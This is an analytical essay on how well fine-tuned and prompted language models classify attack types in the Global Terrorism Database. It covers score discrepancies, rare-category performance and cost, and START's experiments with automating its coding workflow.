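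A more informative baseline would be a method that takes little compute and that a researcher might use instead, such as a keyword list for each attack type or a small classifier trained on the same labels. ConfliBERT is one such classifier, and it outperforms ConflLlama.

### Results by attack type

Meher and Brandt published the untuned model's F1 for five of the nine types. Meher's sample of 2,000 events fills in the rest, and the ConflLlama scores are his figures for the full test set:

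| Attack type | Untuned, full test | Untuned, sample | ConflLlama, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing/explosion | 0.549 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Hostage taking (kidnapping) | – | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Armed assault | 0.374 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Facility/infrastructure attack | – | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Assassination | – | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Hijacking | 0.100 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Unknown | – | 0.13 | 0.47 |
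| Hostage taking (barricade incident) | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Classification improved a lot for every attack type, including the rare ones. This is a bit surprising because ConflLlama was probably trained on only a few dozen examples of each rare type. It suggests that Llama had already learned roughly what a hijacking is, and that fine-tuning mostly taught it when to use the label.

The percentage gains that Meher and Brandt highlight are less useful. The largest, 1,464% for unarmed assault, is so high because F1 started near zero, rising from 0.035 to 0.553. (Meher's later figure is 0.54; the two sets of scores differ by up to 0.02.) Barricade incidents have the second-largest percentage gain, 692%, but the smallest absolute gain of the five types on the card, 0.31. F1 for bombings rose by only 65%, but that is an absolute gain of 0.36, and there are 47 times as many bombings as unarmed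 assaults.

The scores for rare types are also uncertain. The test set has 154 hijackings, so if the model finds about 60% of them, chance could move that share by around 8 percentage points either way. In Meher's sample, which had only eight hijackings, ConflLlama's F1 for the type was 0.50 rather than 0.63. These margins are too small to change the comparison with untuned Llama, but they matter to anyone choosing between two fine-tuned models by their scores on rare attacks.

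"Unknown" events are harder to classify than their frequency would suggest. The label marks missing information, so there are few words for a model to learn from. The category also grew from 3.8% of events before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, by Meher's counts. A model that learned the older rate would tend to guess a definite type too often.

### Published scores that don't match

Meher and Brandt's model card lists ConflLlama's accuracy as 0.765 in the main results table, but it also lists a subset accuracy of 0.724. Meher reports 72.41% as the model's "overall accuracy", defined as getting every label decision right for an event. So 0.724 and 72.41% are the same result, and 0.765 comes from a more lenient measure.

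Meher and Brandt don't define the more lenient measure on the card. It most likely compares only the first attack type listed for each event, so an event that START labels as a kidnapping and an armed assault would count as correct if the model gave only "kidnapping". It can't be the share of individual decisions that were right, since a Hamming loss of 0.052 would make that 0.948. The 0.724 figure is safer for comparisons with other models because its definition is known.

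Two other figures look like the same score but are unrelated. Meher reports 72.85% for the Q8 release on his 2,000-event sample, while the card lists 0.729 for the Q4 release on the lenient measure.

The card's macro F1 scores have a bigger problem:

| Release | Accuracy (lenient) | Weighted F1 | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflLlama Q8 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.791 | 0.582 |
| ConflLlama Q4 | 0.729 | 0.718 | 0.749 | 0.286 |
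| Untuned Llama 3.1 | 0.346 | 0.369 | 0.575 | 0.012 |

Compressing the model from Q8 to Q4 appears to lower most measures by about four points and halve macro F1. That would be serious for anyone studying rare attacks, because Q4 would have lost most of its ability to recognise them.

But the card's macro F1 scores can't be ordinary averages over the nine attack types. Untuned Llama's five published F1 scores add up to 1.10, so its macro F1 would be at least 0.12 even if it scored zero on the other four types. The card gives a tenth of that. Q4's 0.286 can't be an ordinary average either, because nine scores with that average add up to only 2.57. Even if Q4 were perfect on bombings and armed assaults, which make up 61% of labels, its weighted F1 could reach only about 0.67, and the card gives 0.718.

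Answers outside the nine listed categories would explain all three numbers. Software often calculates macro F1 over every distinct label in either the data or the model's answers. If a model writes "Hostage Taking" without specifying which kind, that becomes a tenth category with an F1 of zero and lowers the average. ConflLlama's nine published scores add up to 5.78, and dividing by ten gives 0.578, close to the 0.582 on the card. Around nine extra labels would explain Q4's score. Explaining untuned Llama's would take at least 80, which is plausible for a model not trained to keep to the list.

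If this is right, Q4 is somewhat less accurate than Q8 and more likely to invent categories, but its performance on rare attacks probably hasn't fallen by half. Properly averaged over the nine attack types, ConflLlama scores 0.64. On Meher's sample it scores 0.61, against 0.21 for untuned Llama. Researchers with enough memory should still use Q8, because stray labels have to be sorted out by hand.

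### Longer training periods and reworded prompts

Meher and Brandt also trained versions of the model on different periods, from 1990–2005 to all the data before 2017. Performance rose each time they extended the period, with accuracy going from 0.69 to 0.76 and F1 from 0.51 to 0.66 overall. They take this as a sign that models benefit from a longer history because patterns of conflict change.

Other explanations are possible. Extending the period forwards adds more examples, but those examples are also closer in time to the test events and involve the same armed groups and places. If every version trained for the same 1,000 steps, each trained on only about 8,000 events, so which events were available would matter more than how many.

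A change in who wrote the records may also have helped. According to START's codebook, the Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies collected the data for January 1998 to March 2008, another institute took over until October 2011, and START's staff collected the data after that. A model trained on 1990–2005 therefore learned mostly from one organisation's descriptions and was tested on another's. Training a version only on 2012–2016 would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as the full model, that would suggest the earlier records added little.

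Meher and Brandt compared a prompt that mentioned terrorism with a neutral one and found almost no difference. Macro F1 was 0.635 for one and 0.634 for the other. One would expect this after fine-tuning, because the introductory sentence is the same for every event and so can't help the model tell one attack from another. The result suggests that researchers can reword the template without much effect on performance, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle a different kind of event description, such as a long newspaper article.

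### Armed assault or assassination?

One limitation Meher and Brandt list is that ConflLlama sometimes mixes up armed assaults and assassinations. Its F1 score is 0.69 for armed assaults and 0.66 for assassinations, well below its 0.84 for kidnappings.

Assassinations and armed assaults often involve the same weapons and actions. They differ in who the victim was and why the attackers chose that person. Under START's codebook, for example, coders treat the killing of a police officer as an armed assault unless the attackers seem to have targeted that officer for being prominent, which would make it an assassination. An invented summary shows how this can be hard to judge: "Gunmen shot dead a police commander outside his home in Norvale." The location suggests that the attackers were looking for him in particular, but it's unclear whether he was prominent or whether they chose him for that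 reason. START's coders could check the original news reports, while the model has only the summary.

Failed attempts are even harder to classify. If gunmen try to kill a governor but kill two bystanders instead, START records an unsuccessful assassination, but the text reads like an armed assault because the people killed weren't prominent.

The scoring then penalizes each mistake heavily. START usually records a single type unless the attack was a sequence of events, so an assassination with a gun gets only the label "assassination". If the model answers "armed assault", that counts as both a missed assassination and a false armed assault, which lowers the F1 scores for both types. Answering with both labels would still fail the exact-match test.

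More training might reduce these errors but probably wouldn't eliminate them. The encoders that Meher tested make the same mistake, and even ConfliBERT labelled 350 of the 2,990 assassinations as armed assaults. Adding the target type to the model's input might help more, since it would at least distinguish officials from ordinary civilians.

### How far the results carry over to new attacks

Testing on later events is a strength of the study because the mix of attacks changed after 2016. Bombings fell from 49% of events to 39%, and the share of attacks of unknown type tripled. A random split would have hidden this change, since the model would have trained on examples from the same years as the test. ConflLlama did well despite the change, which is decent evidence that it can handle a few years of such shifts.

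The result is weaker evidence about attacks that could not have appeared in Llama 3's pretraining text, because that text may have included news reports of the test events. Such reports could contain details that the summary leaves out, such as how prominent a victim was. The pretraining text may also have included the answers themselves, because START lets the public browse GTD records on its website, where the summary and attack type appear together.

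Untuned Llama's poor results show that it couldn't reproduce START's labels when asked. Earlier exposure to the events could still have had a smaller effect, because fine-tuning could make it easier for the model to use what it had already learned. I'd guess this gave a modest boost at most, concentrated in famous attacks, since most GTD events got little coverage.

Researchers can't answer the question with the GTD alone, because its last events are from 2020. They could instead fine-tune a model whose pretraining text ends before 2017 and see whether its scores fall, or have trained coders label recent attacks by START's rules.

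The other limit is that the model is scored only against START's labels. A score of 0.724 means that ConflLlama's labels matched those of START's coders on 72.4% of events, based on summaries that people at START had already written. Where the coders made a mistake or a debatable choice, the model scores higher by copying it. The score is useful to someone who wants to extend the GTD in the same style, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do with ACLED's categories or another organisation's descriptions. Meher and Brandt report no test of either.

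## ConflLlama compared with smaller specialised models and general-purpose models

Sorting attacks by type doesn't need a model as large as ConflLlama. ConfliBERT labels more attacks correctly with 110 million weights, about a seventieth as many as ConflLlama has. By late 2026, a cheap general-purpose model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the GTD came close to ConflLlama's accuracy, provided the prompt included START's definitions. It fell short mainly on the "unknown" category, which suggests that much of what the specialised models learn from the GTD is how its coders use their labels.

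### Four ways to get a classifier

ConfliBERT is the only model in this comparison whose developers pretrained it specifically on conflict text. Hu, Hosseini and colleagues (2022) introduced it as a version of BERT for political conflict and violence. During pretraining, the model learns to predict missing words. It might learn, for example, that "hostages" is more likely than "results" in "The rebels released the ___ after the family paid". The pretraining text came to 33.7 GB, mostly news reports, with smaller amounts from Wikipedia and bodies such as the United Nations. Fine-tuning on the GTD's labels came afterwards.

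Confli-mBERT and ConflLlama were both built without the conflict pretraining. The fourth option is to prompt a general model without further training. Meher compared the three trained models by exact matches (subset accuracy) on the 37,709 events from 2017 onwards. The table adds Meher and Brandt's result for untuned Llama.

| Model | Design | Weights | Pretrained on conflict text | Fine-tuned on the GTD | Exact matches |
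|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Encoder | 110 million | Yes | Yes | 79.34% |
| Confli-mBERT | Encoder | 149 million | No | Yes | 75.46% |
| ConflLlama | Generative | 8 billion | No | Yes | 72.41% |
| Untuned Llama 3.1 | Generative | 8 billion | No | No | 32.0% |

In numbers of events, ConfliBERT got about 1,460 more exactly right than Confli-mBERT and about 2,600 more than ConflLlama.

### Where the two encoders differ

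Meher's F1 scores for each attack type show a more uneven picture:

| Attack type | Share of test labels | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | ConflLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing/explosion | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Armed assault | 25.5% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Unknown | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Facility/infrastructure attack | 10.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Hostage taking (kidnapping) | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
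| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Hostage taking (barricade incident) | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The two encoders score almost the same on most of the common attack types but differ widely on the three types that each make up less than 1% of labels. For example, ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings, while Confli-mBERT found 40. Meher argues that pretraining on conflict text helps most where labelled examples are scarce. With thousands of labelled kidnappings, a general encoder can learn the category from the labels alone.

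That is a reasonable account of the rare types, but they explain little of the overall gap in accuracy. Meher's counts and precision figures imply that, across the three rare types, Confli-mBERT missed 191 more attacks than ConfliBERT and made about 180 more false identifications. Even if each of those errors affected a different event, they would account for only about 370 of the 1,460-event gap between the models. Most of the rest comes from wrong labels of common types. The small difference of 0.02 in F1 for armed assault corresponds to roughly 1,300 extra false armed assaults. Meher calls the two models "effectively equivalent" for research on bombings, armed assaults and kidnappings, but this overstates their similarity for anyone counting armed assaults.

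Scarce training data doesn't explain the result for assassinations either. The data had 18,575 assassinations and 10,789 kidnappings, yet ConfliBERT leads by 0.13 on assassinations and slightly trails on kidnappings. Perhaps training on a lot of political news helps a model recognise which victims are prominent. Meher's comparison can't confirm this, because the two encoders also differ in architecture and he took ConfliBERT's results from earlier published work instead of retraining it under the same conditions.

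A fairer test would fine-tune several base models on the same texts with the same settings. This is now relatively easy with *conflibertR*, a free package for the statistics language R that lets researchers fine-tune any of seven base models and compare them.

### Problems with some of the published figures

Meher also reports AUC, which measures how well a model ranks events. ConfliBERT averages 0.925 and Confli-mBERT 0.779. He uses the gap to argue that ConfliBERT's advantage shrinks steadily as a type becomes more common, but the two sets of scores almost certainly come from different calculations.

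Confli-mBERT's AUC scores seem to come from its final yes-or-no labels, as ConflLlama's probably do. Confli-mBERT identified 26% of hijackings and correctly excluded almost 100% of other events. The average of those two shares is 0.63, exactly the AUC that Meher lists for it, and the same calculation reproduces its AUC for barricade incidents. For ConfliBERT, the calculation gives 0.82 for hijackings, but Meher lists 0.89, so that figure must come from the model's underlying scores. This difference doesn't affect the F1 gaps, but Confli-mBERT may rank events much better than its AUC suggests. If so, a lower cut-off for hijackings could recover many of those it missed.

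Several other numbers in the preprint conflict:

- Meher gives Confli-mBERT's size as 149 million weights in one place and 177 million in another, and its accuracy as 75.46% in the results but 79.66% in the discussion.
- His table of errors has Confli-mBERT labelling 641 kidnappings as armed assaults, against 107 for ConfliBERT. His text gives 140 and 229, which reverses the ranking.
- He puts ConfliBERT's pretraining corpus at 33 million tokens. A corpus of 33.7 GB would contain several billion.

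None of these changes the order of the three models. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) recalculated the scores for ConfliBERT and ConflLlama from the original predictions and got almost the same exact-match figures. The error counts for kidnappings are best ignored until Meher corrects them.

### The weighted loss for rare attacks

A model can reach a low loss while ignoring hijackings, because only 613 of the 170,623 training events include one. Meher describes a common remedy, which is to multiply the loss on real cases of each type by a weight that grows as the type gets rarer:

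$$w_j = \frac{N}{n_j + 1}$$

Here *N* is the number of training events and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of type *j*. The weight is 2.04 for bombings and 278 for hijackings. If the model gives a real hijacking a score of only 0.10, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.10), or 2.3, and the weighted loss is 640. The loss for a false alarm stays the same, so training pushes the model strongly towards flagging anything that might be a hijacking.

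Meher reports that even this did not make the model reliable on rare types, and concludes that the basic problem is a lack of data. Weighting can't fix that, because it makes the same 613 hijackings count for more without adding new ones. A hijacking that reads differently from all of them is still hard to recognise.

However, the model Meher tested may not have used class weights. His list of limitations names class-weighted loss as a technique that could still narrow the gap, and the model card, *Confli-mBERT* (Meher, 2025), lists only the ordinary loss.

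The results support the same conclusion. A model trained with a weight of 278 on hijackings minimises its loss by predicting one whenever the real chance is above about 0.4%, so it should raise many false alarms. Judging by its F1 score, Confli-mBERT raised only about 22 false alarms, and it missed 114 of the 154 hijackings. The rare attacks it missed in the test set would, on their own, bring the average weighted loss to at least 0.21, but the model card reports a loss of 0.11 on events from 2017 onwards.

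If the weights were missing, the experiment provides little evidence about whether weighting works. Rerunning it would be quick, since training took about four hours.

### Is ConflLlama behind because it is generative?

Meher takes ConflLlama's third place as a sign that encoders are better suited than other models of any size to sorting texts into fixed categories. The amount of training is at least as good an explanation, since Confli-mBERT was trained on more than a hundred times as many examples as ConflLlama. Even so, ConflLlama did better than Confli-mBERT on all three rare attack types, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.37 for hijackings.

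When both designs train on the same events, the encoder's lead can disappear. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* compared an encoder, AfroConfliBERT, with a generative model, AfroConfliLLAMA, on 1,000 ACLED events each from Cameroon and Nigeria. The encoder classified 94.3% of events correctly in Cameroon and 97.2% in Nigeria, and the generative model 96.4% and 97.0%. Four small models that weren't fine-tuned scored between 62% and 79%. The task was easier than the GTD's, with six broad categories such as protests, battles and explosions, so a large difference between the two designs was less likely.

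A longer training run might therefore make ConflLlama as accurate as ConfliBERT, but ConfliBERT is only a seventieth of its size.

### Prompting general models: Meher's test

Meher tested Llama 3.1 and five other general models on 2,000 events. He used three of the six through paid online services and ran the other three, all open-weight, on his own hardware. He asked each model for a probability for each attack type.

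| Model | Exact matches | Macro F1 | F1 for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | 79.70% | 0.708 | 0.65 |
| Confli-mBERT | 75.80% | 0.580 | 0.61 |
| ConflLlama | 72.85% | 0.610 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.85% | 0.602 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.95% | 0.526 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.45% | 0.492 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 51.90% | 0.371 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31.25% | 0.214 | 0.13 |
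| Gemma 2 (9B) | 31.10% | 0.215 | 0.17 |

All three trained models beat all six general ones on exact matches. The gap was smaller on macro F1, which counts every attack type equally: Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Confli-mBERT and nearly as high as ConflLlama. Gemini matched the trained encoders on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95, and had the best score of any model on hijackings, 0.77, though the sample contained only eight hijackings.

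Meher concludes that buying access to a commercial model is no substitute for fine-tuning, but his test is too narrow to support that in general. It used small or inexpensive models, available in February 2026, and a single prompt that named the categories without defining them. Without definitions, a model can't be expected to label a chemical attack an "unarmed assault", as START does.

If Meher did send the models the five worked examples in his appendix, those examples may also have misled them. In one, gunmen shoot civilians in a market, and the sample answer gives assassination a probability of 0.4. Under START's codebook that attack is not an assassination, because nobody singled out a prominent victim. The example therefore gives the wrong rule for the distinction that is hardest for models. None of the five examples illustrated the "unknown" category.

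Meher also plots accuracy against model size and finds that larger models did worse. The plot doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smallest models in it were the ones trained on the task.

### Adding the codebook: a larger test in October 2026

Denney and DiGiuseppe ran newer models on all 37,709 test events, including GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. They also tested JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. Each model labelled every event twice, once with only the category names and once with START's definitions and its ranking of the types.

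Their main measure is how often a model's top answer matches the first attack type that START recorded. ConflLlama scores 76.5% on it, so this must be the "accuracy" of 0.765 that Meher and Brandt's model card reports without defining. Their recalculation also settles how much accuracy ConflLlama's smaller Q4 release loses through compression. Its macro F1 is 0.571, against 0.647 for Q8, so it loses some accuracy on rare attacks, but far less than half.

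The accuracy on known types in the table below is calculated from Denney and DiGiuseppe's other figures and excludes the 4,328 events that START's coders labelled "unknown".

| Model | Accuracy, all events | Accuracy, known types | Macro F1, known types | "Unknown" events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | 84.0% | 87.8% | 0.775 | 55.0% |
| ConflLlama (Q8) | 76.5% | 81.4% | 0.687 | 38.7% |
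| GPT-6 Luna, with codebook | 74.3% | 83.6% | 0.725 | 2.9% |
| JEV, with codebook | 72.1% | 81.3% | 0.734 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with codebook | 68.9% | 77.8% | 0.683 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, names only | 70.9% | 80.1% | 0.631 | 0.1% |
| Untuned Llama 3.1, names only | 34.6% | 38.2% | 0.236 | 7.2% |

With the codebook, Luna does better than ConflLlama on attacks of known type and comes within about four points of ConfliBERT. This comparison somewhat favours the prompted models because they almost never answer "unknown", whereas a trained model is marked wrong if it gives that answer for an attack of known type.

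Luna with the codebook exactly matched the labels of 70.1% of all events, about two points behind ConflLlama. It never gave two types a probability of 0.5 or more for the same event, so it could not exactly match the 7.2% of events with more than one label. Denney and DiGiuseppe tried a prompt that allows multiple labels by asking a separate question about each type, but JEV's exact matches fell to 24.9% with it because the model assigned types far too often.

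The definitions helped most where START uses words differently from ordinary English. Qwen found 28% of assassinations from the category names alone and 75% with the codebook, slightly more than ConfliBERT. Luna's share rose from 48% to 66%. But both models found fewer bombings with the codebook, and Qwen's share fell from 85% to 73%. Denney and DiGiuseppe point to START's ranking, which places four other types above bombing. Another possible cause is the codebook's rule that attacks combining firearms with grenades or other thrown explosives count only as armed assaults, which a model could easily apply too widely.

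General models could score higher than they did in this test, because Denney and DiGiuseppe turned off step-by-step reasoning in Luna and Qwen, and OpenAI sells stronger models than Luna. A stronger model might well outperform ConfliBERT on known types, though this test can't show whether it would.

Like Llama 3, the newer models may have seen GTD records during training. Denney and DiGiuseppe found weak evidence that JEV had not memorised START's labels outright. It hardly ever answered "unknown", a label that a model that had memorised them would reproduce as readily as any other label.

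### The "unknown" category and the coders' conventions

Even when the prompt included the codebook's definition of "unknown", general-purpose models missed at least 93% of the events that START's coders had put in that category. An invented summary shows what probably goes wrong: "Assailants attacked a police checkpoint near Norvale. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt." A sensible reader would guess that the attackers had guns and call it an armed assault, but a coder could equally well answer "unknown" because the report mentions no weapon.

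The definition of "unknown" doesn't specify how much guessing is allowed. The trained encoders had 6,485 labelled examples to learn roughly when START's coders use the category instead of guessing. This category accounts for about three-fifths of ConfliBERT's lead over Luna with the codebook. Even ConfliBERT often gets it wrong. By Meher's count, it labelled 1,717 "unknown" events as armed assaults.

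These results suggest that fine-tuning on the GTD mostly teaches a model START's labelling conventions. General models can tell a bombing from a kidnapping without any training on the database. Adding a few pages of rules to the prompt closes much of the remaining gap on known attack types. The largest gap left is in a category that depends on how coders judge missing information. Knowing how START applies that category is useful for extending the GTD but provides no information about how to carry out an attack.

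Other factors may explain part of the gap. The trained models also learned how common each attack type is, and ConfliBERT was pretrained on conflict text. Denney and DiGiuseppe caution that their design can't separate these effects from that of the conventions. General models may also tend to avoid the answer "unknown". A good test would be to include a dozen real "unknown" events in the prompt. If the models then identified most of the other "unknown" events, what they had lacked would be examples of the convention.

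### Speed and cost

Encoders are much faster, because a generative model needs another pass for every token it writes. ConfliBERT sorts a set of BBC news articles in about 3.5 seconds, while an untuned Llama of ConflLlama's size takes nearly ten minutes. Confli-mBERT labelled all 37,709 test events in 5.5 minutes on an ordinary MacBook. Luna would need about 45 minutes for the same events and JEV about 12, at the rates Denney and DiGiuseppe measured with 16 requests running at once.

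For most research projects, waiting 45 minutes is no hardship, so cost matters more. Here the picture changed within 2026:

| Method | Date | Cost of labelling the 37,709 test events once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February | $18.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February | $9.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | February | $3.77 |
| GPT-6 Luna, names only, results within a day | September | About $0.70 |
| Confli-mBERT on the researcher's own computer | Any | Nothing, after $5–15 for fine-tuning |

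Meher argued in February that fine-tuning was cheaper, especially since researchers usually label their data many times while improving a prompt. At Luna's price, even labelling the data ten times costs about as much as fine-tuning once. Including the codebook makes the prompt longer and raises the cost, but it is still small. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid $7.17 for all 510,681 requests they sent to Luna across seven studies.

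Most of the work in fine-tuning goes into labelling the data. START's staff and their predecessors spent decades coding the events used to fine-tune ConfliBERT, Confli-mBERT and ConflLlama, and a researcher with a new set of categories has no comparable dataset.

Meher also objected that providers change or withdraw commercial models, so a published analysis may be impossible to repeat. This objection has held up better. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent Luna identical requests twice over a few days, with the temperature at zero, it gave the same answer only 95.3% to 97.1% of the time. A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen was less accurate than Luna on this task.

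ConfliBERT is the best of these options for extending the GTD in its existing style, because it is the most accurate, runs on modest hardware and gives repeatable answers. For new categories without labelled examples, a general model with a good codebook is a more practical starting point. ConflLlama, in its current form, is unlikely to be the first choice for any classification job.

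## Whether a model can replace human coders

A model can already do much of the labelling of attack types, but that is a small part of building the GTD. ConflLlama and ConfliBERT both start from a short summary of an attack. Before that summary exists, people have found the attack in the news, checked that it meets START's definition of terrorism and gathered the articles about it. In 2024, START tested language models on some of this other work and concluded that a fully automated GTD would not be accurate enough. The models it used are now well out of date, and START doesn't appear to have published a similar test of newer ones.

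### From news articles to a finished record

Colon, Evans and Hayden (2024), in *The Global Terrorism Database*, describe how START's staff compiled the data. Software did the first rounds of sorting:

| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Download from commercial news services | About 2.2 million a day, or more than 60 million a month |
| Keyword filter and removal of duplicates | About 80,000 a month |
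| Relevance classifier | 10,000–13,000 a month |

The keyword filter looks for combinations such as "arson" with "militant" and excludes contexts such as film. To find duplicates, the software weights each word in an article using TF-IDF, which gives the highest weights to words that are common in that article but rare elsewhere. If two articles have very similar weights, the software keeps only the one from the more trusted outlet. A classifier then scores how likely each remaining article is to describe a terrorist attack.

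People read the remaining articles. In April 2021 they read 13,747, of which 2,255 (16.4%) helped to document an attack. The rest were irrelevant or redundant. The staff identified 1,027 attacks that month but withheld 233 because the sources weren't good enough, so 794 entered the final data.

Coders then reread the articles and filled in more than 100 variables for each attack. START's codebook describes six teams, each responsible for one subject, such as locations or perpetrators. A full-time research assistant led each team of three to six student interns. In a final review, researchers looked for inconsistencies and removed records that did not meet the criteria.

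ConflLlama does only one of these coding tasks, and it can't do the earlier work of finding attacks. Every text it was trained on describes an attack, and none of its categories means "not terrorism". If somebody gave it the 11,492 articles that START's staff read but did not use in April 2021, it would probably assign an attack type to most of them.

### Who writes the summaries

START's codebook doesn't specify who writes the summary of an attack, though it makes the research team responsible for how summaries describe suspects. Colon and colleagues mention that reviewers add "summary variables" during the final check, and these may include the written summary. Either way, the writer presumably had access to the news articles and perhaps to the codes.

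The wording of a summary may therefore give away the label. Here are two invented summaries of the same attack:

> Gunmen fired at a judge's car in Norvale. The judge was unharmed.

> Gunmen tried to assassinate a judge in Norvale. The judge was unharmed.

A model can label a description of an assassination correctly from a single word. If the writer chose that word because a colleague had already coded the attack as an assassination, the model is partly copying a human decision. Its score would then overstate how well it could label attacks from news articles.

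The existing results don't show how common this is. Many summaries clearly lack such an obvious clue, because ConfliBERT labelled 350 assassinations as armed assaults. But ConfliBERT also found 55% of "unknown" events, while general models found less than 3% even with START's definitions. Stock phrases that START's writers use when information is missing and the coders' unwritten conventions could each explain some of that gap.

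Researchers could test this directly by giving a classifier the original news articles instead of the summaries. Its accuracy would probably fall, partly because articles are longer and often cover several events. Researchers could isolate the effect of wording by asking people who haven't seen the codes to write new summaries from the same articles. Meher and Brandt acknowledge that ConflLlama's performance depends on the quality and detail of the descriptions, and GTD summaries are much tidier than most news.

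### Finding relevant articles

In a 2016 pilot study, START compared automated datasets with ones that people had helped to code. The automated datasets had very high rates of false, missing and duplicate events, and one listed more than 900 successful assassinations of Barack Obama. By 2024, language models had improved enough for START to look into full automation again, this time with computer scientists at the University of Maryland. They wanted to reduce the cost of the database and the delay before publication.

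Colon and colleagues report that the team trained RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, to recognise relevant articles. The training data came from 19,295 late-2020 articles that START's staff had reviewed. RoBERTa was 95% accurate, compared with 54% for the existing classifier.

That comparison probably makes the old classifier look worse than it is. The team trained RoBERTa on articles that the old classifier had already marked as relevant. If the test articles came from the same collection, the old classifier had marked all of them as relevant, and its 54% is the share that actually were. That score would leave out the tens of thousands of articles the classifier correctly discards every month.

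In a trial on articles from February 2022, staff read a random 500 of those that RoBERTa had marked as relevant and used 358 (71.6%). At that rate, they could have found the 2,255 useful articles from April 2021 by reading about 3,150 articles instead of 13,747.

This assumes that RoBERTa would have let nearly all the useful articles through. The February trial can't confirm that, because the staff sampled only articles that RoBERTa had accepted. Missing a relevant article is worse than reading an irrelevant one, because if only one article reports an attack and the filter rejects it, the attack never enters the database and nobody knows it is missing.

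### Grouping articles by attack

Staff next identified 371 attacks described in the 500 articles. The team tested whether four automated methods could group the articles by attack as the staff had. Two of the methods used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Method | How it groups articles | Precision | Recall | F1 | Groups identical to the staff's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | By similar word weights | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |
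| Embedding | By similar meaning, as represented by a language model | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | By asking whether two articles describe the same attack | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini with segmentation | By splitting articles into one passage per attack, then asking the same question | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 203 |

Precision and recall here measure whether the right articles ended up in each group. The best method exactly reproduced 203 of the 371 groups, or 55%.

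Splitting the articles helped so much because many of them covered several attacks. The staff's groups averaged 1.8 articles each, or about 670 placements in total, but used only 358 different articles, so each of these articles belonged to nearly two groups on average. The three methods that didn't split articles could put each one in only one group, so they could match at most about 54% of the staff's placements. The embedding method's recall of 0.51 is close to that limit, although they may not be exactly comparable if the team averaged recall over groups. Colon and colleagues suggest relaxing the one-group rule in future tests.

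They also write that embedding reduced missed articles by 82% compared with TF-IDF, but the reduction calculated from their recall figures is about 46%, from 91% of articles missed to 49%.

Even so, they recommended embedding for everyday use because it was much cheaper than the best method. If a model has to compare every pair of articles, 500 articles require about 125,000 comparisons and 10,000 require about 50 million. They considered segmentation with a commercial model too expensive and could not find an open model that did it well enough.

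### Suggesting codes

In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini extracted nine variables from the articles about each attack. Three groups of coders handled 212 incidents each, half unaided and half with the model's output shown as suggestions they could accept. The suggestions reduced the average time per incident from 236 to 197 seconds, or by about 16%.

The saving depended on how the articles had been grouped:

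| Group of articles | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group from staff and software | 220 seconds | 173 seconds | 21% |
| Staff's group, which the software did not reproduce | 271 seconds | 260 seconds | 4% |
| Software's group, with some wrong articles | 233 seconds | 175 seconds | 25% |

The 4% saving could easily be due to chance, because coding times varied widely. The incidents with this saving were also the slowest to code without help, so the suggestions may help least with the hardest cases.

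The 25% time saving is not clearly an improvement, because coders ought to slow down enough to notice when some of the articles are about a different attack. Colon and colleagues found that coders' answers agreed more with the model's when they could see its suggestions, and took this as a sign that the suggestions were useful. But coders may have accepted answers that they would otherwise have questioned. The published results cover time and agreement, but not whether the final codes were more accurate. START could test this by having senior staff check the same incidents without knowing which coders had help.

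Coders accepted 66% of the suggestions overall. The share was 92% for the country, 79% for the number killed, 59% for the attack type and 40% for the location. Some of the rejected suggestions were correct but too vague, such as a province when the coder needed a town. Labelling from raw news articles is also harder than labelling from GTD summaries, as the figure for attack types illustrates.

A better filter would probably save far more work than suggested codes. If suggested codes saved 39 seconds per attack, they would save about 11 hours on the 1,027 attacks from April 2021. Reading 10,600 fewer articles would save about 177 hours, if each takes a minute. Suggestions could save more if they covered all the variables instead of nine.

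Colon and colleagues concluded that START still needed both people and AI. They proposed that the model give no answer when its confidence is low, and that START might eventually accept its highest-confidence answers without review. They also suggested publishing a few basic facts about each attack quickly and replacing them later with fully checked data.

### What has changed since 2024

START had already stopped adding to the GTD, but it has a newer database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V), which covers the United States. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence in the United States* describes the project team's plan to build on the GTD's workflow and software. People still do the main work. According to START, trained full-time researchers identify the events, staff and students code them, and a manager or principal investigator reviews all the details. START also intends to keep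 a delay of at least a month so that the facts can become clearer.

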